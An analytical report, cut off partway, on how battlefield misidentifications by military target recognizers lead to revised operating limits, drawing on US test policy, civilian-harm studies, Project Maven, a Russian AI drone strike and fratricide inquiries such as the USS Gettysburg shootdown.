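# How battlefield misidentifications revise the stated limits of target recognizers

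## What a stated limit is and how a field error could change it

A target recognizer is software that assigns a class or identity, such as "tank" or "hostile missile", to an object that a sensor has detected. Air defence batteries, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, drones and some guided missiles carry one. Its output may go to a person who decides whether to fire, or straight to the weapon's guidance. In the United States, a person still usually decides, at least on paper. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revision described systems in which "a human initiates actions" as current practice and looked ahead to systems that act under human monitoring.

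A misidentification is a wrong class or identity given to a real object, whether or not anyone then fires. Some do no harm because someone catches the wrong label or nobody acts on it. The worst lead to civilian deaths or to fratricide, also called friendly fire, in which a side's weapons kill or wound its own forces.

Before a military force fields a target recognizer, testers measure how often it errs under particular conditions, and officials write those conditions down. A stated limit is one of these conditions, such as a range, a kind of weather, a type of terrain or a list of target types, within which the tested performance is supposed to hold. In war, recognizers then encounter conditions that nobody tested. This report examines how an error in combat can change the written limit and how long that takes. Most public evidence on this is American, and much of it concerns older rule-based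 systems or people identifying targets by eye, so it applies only partly to recognizers that learn from data.

### Rules, signature tables and learned models

In the older form of recognizer, engineers write the logic themselves. An air defence program may compare an object's speed, altitude and heading with a range of values for each class, and label anything fast and steeply descending as a ballistic missile. Other programs use a signature table, which lists measured characteristics such as a known radar's frequency and pulse pattern, and pick the entry that fits best. Many also use the result of IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question and answer between a sensor and an aircraft or vehicle. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friendly crew's transponder may be broken or badly set. When such a recognizer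 errs, an engineer can in principle find and edit the rule or table entry that produced the wrong label.

A learned recognizer has no such entry. Developers collect many correctly labeled images or radar returns, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's rulebook for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, likewise distinguishes conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand, from AI-enabled systems, which derive theirs from patterns in the training data. It also warns testers that several training runs on the same data can yield different models.

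To correct a learned recognizer, developers usually have to add examples and retrain it, which produces a new model. They cannot carry over the old test results, because the change that fixed errors in dust may have caused errors elsewhere. The new model therefore needs re-approval, the renewed testing and sign-off required before anyone may use a changed recognizer. Edited rules need checking too, but the engineer knows which lines changed.

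Unless developers build in a way to return "unknown", a learned recognizer assigns one of its classes to every input, and its confidence score can be high even when the training data contained nothing similar.

### How a test produces a figure, and what the figure covers

For learned systems, the Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set from the same population. They share a test set with the testers, who use it to assess the finished model. The testers also withhold an independent test set from the developers. It shares no items with the other three and must include some examples unlike the training data ("out-of-distribution" examples), so that testers can see how the model performs when the surroundings change. The department's manual mainly covers supervised learning (training on labelled examples),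 which includes ordinary image and radar classifiers. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning.

Three measures recur. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Recall is the share of real tanks that the recognizer labels as tanks. Precision is the share of objects labelled as tanks that really are tanks. All three depend on ground truth, meaning what the object really was, established by evidence independent of the recognizer. On a test range, ground truth is easy to establish because the testers parked the vehicles themselves.

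A model that does well on stored images may still fail on a moving vehicle with a tired crew, so testers then evaluate the whole system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing of weapons with or without AI, trained operators must use a system representative of the one that units will receive, in realistic conditions that include relevant extremes. The testers' reports must record the test conditions and the limitations of the test. Similarly, a learned recognizer's model card, a short document from its developers, describes what the model is for and how it performed in various conditions. These reports and model cards provide the information for a stated limit. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year.

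An overall error rate from a test is a weighted average. If testers ran a share *w* of the trials in each condition and the recognizer erred at a rate *e* there, then

overall error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

The average can mislead in the field for two reasons. Combat may mix the tested conditions in different proportions, such as more long-range shots and fewer short ones. If the testers published the separate rates, users can recompute the average. Combat may also add a condition that was never tested, in which case the sum has no *e* for it.

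The mix of objects affects precision just as strongly. Suppose, for illustration, that a recognizer labels 90 of every 100 tanks correctly and mislabels 2 of every 100 trucks as tanks. On a range with 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it labels 92 vehicles as tanks, and 90 of them are tanks, so its precision is 98%. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 trucks, the same recognizer labels 9 tanks correctly and mislabels 20 trucks as tanks, so its precision is 31%.

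Testers can't cover every condition a target recognizer might face, so they should state where the gaps in their testing begin. Five kinds of weather, four range bands, three times of day and ten vehicle types already make 600 combinations, before adding camouflage, damage or an enemy trying to fool the sensor. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's test office acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

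An invented example will serve for the rest of the argument. A vehicle recognizer has approval for use in daylight and clear air at ranges under 3 km. In 200 test trials under those conditions it made 4 false identifications, a rate of 2%. A unit takes it to a dry region, the wind gets up, and the crews go on using it in dust. The recognizer still puts a label on every vehicle. The error rate in dust might be 2%, or 5%, or 40%; the 200 trials supply no way of telling, because none of them took place in dust. (How many field errors it would take to settle the matter is a statistical question of its own.)

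### Where the limit is written

A gunner is unlikely ever to read the test report. The limit reaches users through other documents, each with its own owner and its own procedure for amendment:

- A technical manual is the standing instruction book for the equipment, with its approved ranges, settings and conditions of use.
- A safety message is a notice to every unit that holds the equipment, warning of a hazard or forbidding a particular use.
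- Rules of engagement set out when and against whom forces may fire, sometimes with a demand for a second source of identification.
- A mission order is a commander's instruction for one operation, and can narrow any of the above for that place and day.

Because the documents have different owners, a limit can change in one but not in another. A commander may ban use of the hypothetical recognizer in dust while the manual still specifies "clear air" without a visibility figure.

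The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) governs autonomy in weapons. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified system must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The procedure exempts semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose recognizer only advises a gunner, and several kinds of operator-supervised defence for bases, ships and vehicles. The boundary is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the White House's *President Donald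 J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced that the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, is to issue an updated directive.

Approvals can also be conditional or time-limited. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems. Where testing points to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that operators can start while others complete the longer-term documentation. Operators may therefore receive the equipment before some of the written limits on its recognizers. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A field error would presumably reopen the review only if someone could present it as a sign of material change.

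### The path back in five steps

For an error in the field to alter any of these documents, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the error. A recognizer does not flag its own mistakes. In the dust example a gunner may look through an ordinary sight and see that the "enemy carrier" is a friendly truck, or nobody may look. The Department of Defense wants test organizations to support monitoring of fielded AI systems, with automated alerts for instance, and to enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual departure of incoming data from the data behind the model.

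2. Someone establishes what the object was. Ground truth no longer comes free. It has to come from wreckage, position records, radio logs or witnesses, and engineers also need the sensor recording if they are to tell the effect of dust from that of a bad viewing angle.

3. The finding reaches a person who can act on it. The gunner cannot retrain a model, and the engineer who can may be on another continent. One channel is the deficiency report, a formal report from a unit to the office responsible for a piece of equipment that it failed or fell short. Another is a lessons-learned system, a database and staff process that collects observations from operations and assigns someone to act on them. At the receiving end, the Department of Defense requires program managers to keep a tracker of system deficiencies and to hold regular review boards.

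4. Someone decides whether the limit or the model is wrong. This may take further trials, and the people with the authority to decide are often not the people who know most about the incident.

5. The change reaches users. It may be a new model, a new sentence in a manual or an interim restriction, which is a temporary order narrowing how a weapon may be used while engineers examine the cause of a failure.

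The decision in step 4 requires judgment. In the invented case, the error happened in dust, outside the written conditions, so it does not contradict the 2% figure. An engineer could correctly close the report by noting that the unit broke the limit, but the next crew would face the same problem, because "clear air" is hard to apply from inside a vehicle without a visibility figure. The better remedy might be to keep the model and state the limit more precisely. If dust is normal in the region, however, a more precise limit would amount to switching the recognizer off, and commanders will press for a retrained one.

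An error at 2 km at noon on a clear day would fall inside the stated limit, so it would bear directly on the 2% error rate. But that rate implies about one error in every 50 identifications, so a single error should be expected.

U.S. Department of Defense policy provides for follow-on operational testing of fielded systems after a modification, an observed loss of performance or a move to a new environment. It leaves each program manager to work out with the testers what will trigger a new evaluation. The policy exempts urgent acquisitions, the quick-reaction route for equipment that units need in under two years, but those programs must plan a post-deployment assessment and the correction of known deficiencies instead. Wartime purchases are the most likely to take this route and to meet conditions that nobody had time to test.

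### Revision delay

Revision delay is the time from a misidentification in the field to a changed limit or order in the hands of users. If the steps follow one another, it is the sum of their durations:

revision delay = *t*(notice) + *t*(establish) + *t*(report) + *t*(decide) + *t*(deliver)

The delay in revising a limit starts at the misidentification, even if nobody notices the error for a month, and does not end when headquarters signs the revision. Steps can also overlap. A cautious commander may forbid use of the recognizer in dust before anyone has worked out what the object was, which shortens the delay but relies on weaker evidence.

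One incident can thus have a short revision delay and a slow repair. If the invented unit bans its recognizer in dust after two days and receives a retrained model after seven months, the revision delay is two days and the time to a corrected model is seven months. Both numbers are useful because the unit can't use the recognizer in dust until the new model arrives.

Measured delays also make the path from field error to revised limit look faster than it is, because an error that nobody ever notices has no end date and drops out of any average.

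The delay matters because crews keep using the equipment in the meantime. If the hypothetical unit makes 20 identifications a day in dust and the change takes 30 days to arrive, crews will act on 600 more labels. About 12 of those would be wrong at the tested error rate, but that rate was measured in clear air and may not hold in dust.

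## How anyone learns that a recognizer was wrong

In combat, ground truth usually comes from friendly losses, wreckage, recorded sensor data, imagery taken after a strike, or reports from civilians and journalists. Some of this evidence arrives within minutes and some after years, and each source misses certain kinds of error. In most of the public cases, people identified the target by eye or on a video feed.

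### Friendly losses

Friendly-fire errors come to light fastest because the troops under attack have radios and every reason to use them. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, described several cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy, wondered whether it was a friendly recognition panel, and decided that it was a rocket. After they fired, they saw red smoke, the signal to cease fire, and heard by radio that they had hit a British unit. At Nasiriyah, aircraft attacked a company of US Marines at least eight times, and about 20 minutes passed before anyone suspected friendly fire.

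On 2 April 2003 the Patriot air defence system, a rule-based recognizer, classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. An early warning aircraft had been reporting the jet as friendly, so the correct identification was available before the launch, but the Patriot operator had not been monitoring those reports.

Investigating friendly losses reveals only the errors that led to them. When a recognizer labels a friendly helicopter as hostile and the crew holds its fire, there is no casualty to investigate. If it labels an enemy as a friend, the enemy may attack by surprise, and the survivors may not think to ask what the recognizer displayed.

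### Wreckage

Wreckage can establish what the object was and, if parts of the weapon survive, what struck it. Investigators may reach it within hours or days if their own side holds the ground, but if the enemy does, they may wait months or never get access. Fire and explosives destroy detail, and the wreckage does not show what label the recognizer gave the object.

Even a force that could visit a site may not do so. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, obtained the files by suing the Department of Defense. Hathaway and Khan found one case in which military officials went to the site to collect evidence, in the al-Jadida district of Mosul. A strike there on two snipers in March 2017 had set off explosives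 inside a building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering in it.

### Recorded sensor data

A recording preserves what the crew or the recognizer had to work with. Reviewers can replay it the same day, and sometimes that is enough to reveal the mistake. After a strike in Ramadi in November 2015, reviewers watched the video and concluded that an "unknown heavy object" someone had dragged into a building was a person of small stature, probably a child. In other cases, someone had made the correct identification before the strike. CNA recounts a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which imagery analysts watching a drone feed told the drone's crew that children were present. The ground force that made the decision to strike never learned of this, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

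A recording has the same limits as the sensor that made it, so dust that hid a vehicle's shape from the recognizer will also hide it from the reviewer, unless another sensor captured it. Sometimes reviewers have no recording at all. In September 2015, a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians after targeting staff interpreted men opening a gate for cars as "access control" at an Islamic State headquarters. The reviewers had no video because of an equipment error.

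### Post-strike imagery

Cameras usually stay on a target for a short time after the weapon hits. The military uses this footage for battle damage assessment, to judge whether the strike had the intended effect on the enemy. The footage Hathaway and Khan describe often lasted seconds or a few minutes, too short to show survivors leaving a collapsed building or rescuers bringing out bodies. Smoke blocked the view in much of it, and roofs hid people indoors.

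Footage is most useful for showing that someone walked into view while the weapon was in the air. That happened in more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, though these accounted for only 10% of the casualties it acknowledged. Footage is much weaker evidence of what a building was. When people reported deaths at a former bakery and a former fire station in Tabqa, Syria, the military had two minutes of video of one site, obscured by heat and smoke, and none of the other. It rejected the claims for insufficient evidence.

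Post-strike imagery can also reinforce a mistaken identification. North of Raqqa, operators decided that white bags in a walled compound held ammonium nitrate for explosives. They hit a truck leaving the compound, took what looked like secondary explosions as proof of its cargo, and obtained approval to strike three buildings. A later review found neither ammonium nitrate nor secondary explosions. The operators had seen the weapon's effects reflected off a nearby building, and the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

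### Reports from civilians and journalists

People on the ground know who died and what a destroyed building was used for. Their reports can arrive quickly when local authorities are in contact with the force that fired. In Kunar, Afghanistan, in 2011, US soldiers attacked a group they took for armed men digging a fighting position. Within an hour, the district police told the soldiers they had hit girls cutting grass with sickles.

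In an air campaign over enemy-held cities, the same information took far longer to emerge. The military's assessment of the strike on the Mosul homes is dated nearly 17 months after the attack, and a *New York Times* article by a relative of the dead helped prompt it. The military first rejected claims about another Mosul strike, which killed 18 people in April 2015. It accepted them in April 2018, after Khan had reported from the scene.

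A witness can't say what label appeared on a screen and may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb, and nobody reports harmless errors. But for many strikes, witnesses were the only source. A former senior official told Khan that "Inside the military, you would almost never know" of a misidentification, because no teams followed the fighting to ask.

### Which errors come to light

An air force that loses a jet to its own side's missile will investigate, because it has a missing pilot and a launch record. But when a missile hits a decoy, the decoy burns and the crew believes it destroyed a launcher. The post-strike image may support that belief. The enemy soldiers who built the decoy are best placed to know otherwise, and they have good reason to keep quiet.

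A military can count dead civilians as enemy fighters. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, the US military acknowledged killing 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the confirmed dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms, the *New York Times* reported. The ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties.

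Even a named target can be wrongly recorded as dead. American officials confirmed to Australia that a 2016 strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Islamic State recruiter. Months later he turned up alive, trying to cross into Turkey. If he had stayed hidden, he would presumably still be listed as dead.

The errors that reach engineers are a skewed sample. Retraining on them may make a recognizer better at sparing friendly aircraft but no better at rejecting decoys. To correct an error count for this skew, engineers must estimate how many errors of each kind went unseen.

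### What studies of civilian harm have counted

CNA attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification, which it defines as targeting civilians after mistaking them for military targets. The figure comes from analysis of operations, but CNA gives no sample size or period with it, so readers cannot tell how uncertain it is. These were errors of human judgment, in which soldiers misread behaviour or appearance, attached intelligence to the wrong person, or lost track of the situation around them.

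The figure is much lower in the American files from Iraq and Syria. The military had judged a little over 200 of the reports credible, meaning that a civilian casualty was more likely than not, and about 1,100 non-credible. A *New York Times* review of the credible files found misidentification in 4% of them, or roughly nine cases. At the sites its reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and these accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

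The gap between 4% and 17% is consistent with a large undercount, but it does not measure how many misidentifications the military overlooked, because the two sets of incidents differ. The reporters went to about 60 sites from the credible files and three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Other comparisons also suggest undercounting. The military acknowledged dead or injured children in 27% of credible incidents, compared with 62% in the ground sample, and the reporters' count of civilian casualties was nearly double the military's. Khan led that reporting, so the newspaper's review and Hathaway and Khan's article are largely one body of evidence.

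The percentages do not contradict CNA's either. CNA counts casualties, while the 4% and 17% are shares of incidents. CNA's examples also include soldiers at an observation post and a sniper team, who had to judge within minutes whether someone was a threat. Many strikes on the Islamic State were planned attacks on buildings, where a common error was failing to notice civilians inside. If the building really was a military target, that error is not misidentification.

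People made these identifications, so none of these figures can serve as an error rate for a target recognizer. They are better evidence of how seldom a military establishes ground truth after a strike, and discovering a learned recognizer's errors would depend on the same procedures. Just under 12% of the credible incidents led to a full investigation, and only a quarter led to any further review, recommendation or lesson learned. In the Raqqa cotton gin case, the reviewers advised against a full investigation, saying it would not produce new information or lessons.

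### Whether a recognizer was involved

Even if an investigator establishes that a destroyed car belonged to a civilian, an engineer still needs to know whether a recognizer labelled the car and, if so, which model did, a problem called attribution.

Airwars, the non-profit whose allegations had prompted most of the assessments in the American files, tried to trace one death to one system in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies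 learned recognizers to drone video, satellite images and radar. The Department of Defense later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

A Central Command spokesperson, asked whether AI had caused the error, said there was no indication that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that the technology officer had described. The second statement may mean that no record links the software to the strike, or only that the press office did not search a record that does. The civilian harm assessment would not have helped answer the question. Airwars has read hundreds of these assessments and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target.

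Attribution alone would not show that the recognizer erred in al-Rawi's case. If the parked car was the intended military target, the recognizer may have labelled it correctly, and the failure was in not seeing or not expecting a man beside it.

Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape abruptly. That figure could be the basis for a stated limit, but checking the limit against combat results would require knowing which strikes used the software and which version of the model they used.

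The software's role in one early strike became public only after seven years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said the men were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

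If Barakat is right, Maven correctly labeled the object a vehicle, and the mistake was a person's decision to treat it as a threat. Retraining the recognizer would not have corrected that mistake, but a written limit on what a detection alone can justify might have.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 after its developers trained models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. She reports that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI, and she found no evidence that AI reduced it. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and without such records a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of more frequent strikes or looser rules. Still, the finding counts against any claim that early use in Somalia demonstrably protected civilians.

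### What investigators inferred from a Russian drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a *New York Times* report published seven weeks after the attack, describes their evidence.

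The drones that experts examined had cameras but no antennas that would let an operator steer them. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run a learned recognizer. Ukrainian officials said the computer's data was unencrypted, so experts could open it. The experts found terrain images, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that they said listed the kinds of object it had learned to recognize and attack.

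Without an antenna or a signal, the drone is very unlikely to have been piloted remotely. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Russia tests a new AI weapon) points out that it could still have followed a preset route to a fixed point. The list of target classes supports self-targeting, since a drone on such a route would not need one. The investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks by itself.

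This evidence has gaps. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones, which had failed to detonate, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but the reading of the code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, though Rzeczpospolita reports that her claim depends on the findings being confirmed.

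The case also does not show a misidentification. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. It may have recognized a propane tank correctly but flown badly. The code can show which classes the recognizer could identify, but a record of the flight would be needed to establish which object it selected on 6 July.

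### What a log would have to record

An event log is a record that the system writes automatically each time it produces a label. Four entries would answer most of the questions left open in these cases:

- The model version, because an error by an old model is weak evidence about its successor.
- The input, meaning the image or radar return that the recognizer processed and not only the compressed video that a crew watched. Engineers can then run it through the same model, see whether the wrong label comes out again, and later try it on a replacement.
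- The score, which shows whether the recognizer was confident or barely chose one class over another. If the wrong labels cluster at low scores, raising the threshold for displaying a label may help. Confident errors call for new training data or a narrower limit.
- The operator's action, such as accepting the label, overriding it or not looking.

In the invented dust example, an engineer without a log has only the gunner's sentence about dust. With a log, the engineer also has the image and can search for other low-contrast images from the same week. Overrides help engineers find suspected errors quickly, but they are not ground truth, because a gunner can be wrong too.

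The log has to include labels that nobody acted on as well as those that led to a shot, since otherwise no one can work out an error rate. It also needs the time and the object's position, so that investigators can match a label with a later report from the ground. Even simple records have contained errors. US aircraft struck two Islamic State "headquarters" in Tabqa in 2017, but the strike database had the correct location for only one, so reviewers could consult only one battle damage assessment. Units also have to keep their logs long enough, because one that deletes them after 90 days would have had nothing to compare with the Mosul reports, which took between 17 months and three years to change the military's account.

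Even a good log would not settle every case. It can show that the recognizer returned "vehicle" with a high score and that the operator accepted it, as may have happened at Barisha, without showing who was inside.

Logs are even harder to get from a one-way attack drone, because the explosion destroys whatever is stored on board and a drone that keeps radio silence cannot send its log home first. Its developers get the fullest data from drones that fail to explode, if they can recover them. Ukraine had the ones that came down intact at Zaporizhzhia.

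## Fratricide investigations and what they changed

Misidentifications come to light fastest when they cause friendly losses, and a military can order its own witnesses to make statements about them. If field errors lead to revised limits for target recognizers anywhere, they should do so in these cases.

No public evidence links any of the four cases below to a learned recognizer. In 1994 pilots identified helicopters by eye, and in 2003 a rule-based system classified aircraft as missiles. In 2024 a ship's crew relied on the displays of another rule-based system. The public still does not know who or what made the identification in the 2026 case.

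### How the two kinds of inquiry work

The US armed forces examine a fratricide in two ways, sometimes both at once. One is a safety investigation, which aims to prevent a repeat. Its members promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the testimony to punish anyone. A radar operator can therefore admit that he ignored a warning light, or that the whole watch had been ignoring it for weeks.

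A legal inquiry examines who was responsible and gives the facts to the officers who decide on discipline, to bereaved families and to the public. The Navy calls its version a command investigation, and the Air Force calls its version an accident investigation board. Witnesses have reason to say less because their statements can be used against them later.

After a friendly fire incident, Department of Defense rules require the combatant commander, the general or admiral who runs US operations in a region, to convene a legal inquiry. This takes priority over any safety investigation, which may follow. An officer from outside the unit usually conducts the inquiry. Air Force Times reports that after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in 2024, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the inquiry. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded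 US naval forces in Europe and Africa, approved it.

The investigating officer writes findings of fact, opinions and recommendations, then sends them up the chain of command. Each reviewing commander can approve, reject or rewrite them. In one endorsement that U.S. Pacific Fleet published after a fatal aircraft loss, the admiral approved the findings but rewrote one about where a pilot had been sitting, because two enclosures conflicted.

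The investigating officer can't order anyone to carry out the recommendations. Reviewing admirals can tell their own ships to retrain, or to fire only under stricter conditions, but the software belongs to a program office ashore. That office has its own budget and schedule, and it also learns of faults through separate formal equipment reports. A recommendation to repair software is therefore often a request to people outside the chain of command that endorsed it.

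The public also sees less of a safety investigation than of a command investigation. The confidential parts of a safety investigation stay inside the safety offices. Naval Safety Command's public reading room has a heading for redacted safety investigation reports, with "None" listed under it. The military releases command investigations with parts removed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *FOIA Records* lists the legal grounds for removal, which include classified information, internal deliberations and personal privacy. The first two could cover much of what an engineer would want to know about a recognizer's failure.

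An investigation may also go unpublished until someone requests it. In March 2023, LaGrone requested the file on a jet that the carrier Harry S. Truman had lost in heavy weather nearly nine months earlier (*F/A-18E Super Hornet Loss in Mediterranean Sea Investigation*, 2023).

Inquiries meant to prevent another incident stay mostly secret, while those meant to assign responsibility are published, so published findings tend to focus on people's conduct more than on equipment. A ship may receive a new software setting, or a new rule about when to fire, without any public record, so public files can seldom show that nothing changed.

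### The dates

For these cases the public mostly has the dates of the paperwork, which are not enough to work out a revision delay.

| Aircraft lost | Shootdown | First interim restriction | End of inquiry | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US Black Hawks, Iraq | 14 April 1994 | Date unclear | 27 May 1994 | 13 July 1994 (90 days) |
| British Tornado, hit by a Patriot | 23 March 2003 | Before 2 April, exact date unclear | Date unclear | May 2004 (about 14 months) |
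| US Navy F/A-18, hit by a Patriot | 2 April 2003 | Date unclear | Date unclear | December 2004 (about 20 months) |
| US Navy F/A-18F, hit by USS Gettysburg | 22 December 2024 | None public | No public date | 4 December 2025 (347 days) |
| Three US F-15Es, Kuwait | 2 March 2026 | None public | Unknown | None known |

### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

Two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots had queried the helicopters by IFF (identification friend or foe), but the Black Hawks were transmitting a code meant for flights outside the zone, as they had on earlier missions without anyone correcting them. A second, encrypted mode also failed, and investigators never determined why. The pilots then flew past the helicopters and mistook them, with their external fuel tanks, for Soviet-built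 Hinds in Iraqi service. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier that morning but did not step in.

The Air Force's accident investigation board finished in 43 days. A court martial acquitted one of the radar controllers in June 1995, and that August the Air Force's chief of staff barred the F-15 pilots and several controllers from flying duties for three years. The Pentagon also promised retraining and closer coordination between helicopter flights and the rest of the air operation. It is much harder to establish what commanders in Iraq restricted in the first days.

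The wrong code was easy to fix, since an order can assign a code and a controller can check that crews use it. Visual identification is harder to improve. Tests could have measured how reliably a fighter pilot flying past at several hundred miles an hour can tell one helicopter from another, and how that changes with distance and with the equipment mounted on the helicopters' sides. The rules of engagement could then have stated the result as a limit. The best-known consequences of the inquiry concerned discipline and coordination, and did little to improve pilots' ability to identify helicopters by sight.

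### The ten days between the Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18 described earlier after classifying it as a ballistic missile. No formal inquiry could have produced a revised limit in the ten days between the two incidents, so only an interim restriction could have helped, and there seems to have been one.

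According to later published accounts, commanders ordered Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby unless told otherwise. On 2 April a crew that believed a missile was coming brought its launchers to ready while the system was still set to fire automatically, and the system fired. The restriction added a step before a launch but did not change the rules the Patriot used to classify targets. No public account describes a change to those rules in the ten days before the launch.

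The Patriot's IFF equipment also stayed the same. In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment had performed poorly in the war. The same problem had already appeared in training exercises and had not been fixed. The task force also wanted operators to have more control over what the system did automatically.

Commanders publicly attributed friendly fire to battlefield conditions. Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* reports that on 5 April 2003 the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, told reporters that every measure had been taken to avoid such incidents, but that battlefield conditions did not always allow them to be eliminated. He may have been referring to effort, but as a claim about equipment his statement was too strong, given what the exercises had already shown.

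### USS Gettysburg and the faults it sailed with

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg uses Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks, IFF replies and data from other units so the crew can identify each track. American Homefront Project (2025) reports that the ship was the first to deploy from a disputed program to extend the life of the Navy's ageing cruisers, and it had been in the Red Sea for less than a week.

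On the night of the shootdown, the cruiser's crew mistook two returning F/A-18F Super Hornets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The two airmen in one jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the lost jet. A count based on official statements would therefore have included one misidentification instead of three.

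The identification equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that sailors told investigators about IFF displays stuck on old data, missing replies in the newest encrypted mode, and replies that the system did not match with the right track. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, had also been dropping out. According to Air Force Times, it was down that evening from about six until just after nine. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units.

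While the jets were on their way back, a new watch that did not know about the IFF malfunction took over in the ship's combat information center, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The ship reduced its radar coverage until just before the engagements so that it could land its own helicopter. An airborne early warning aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown".

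Investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. They also concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

### Why a known fault did not become a limit on firing

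In hindsight, it is easy to write a suitable interim restriction, which would tell crews to disregard missing replies while IFF is unreliable and not to fire at a contact near the carrier without another source of identification. Nobody with the authority to issue such an order did so, for reasons that go beyond one captain's lapse.

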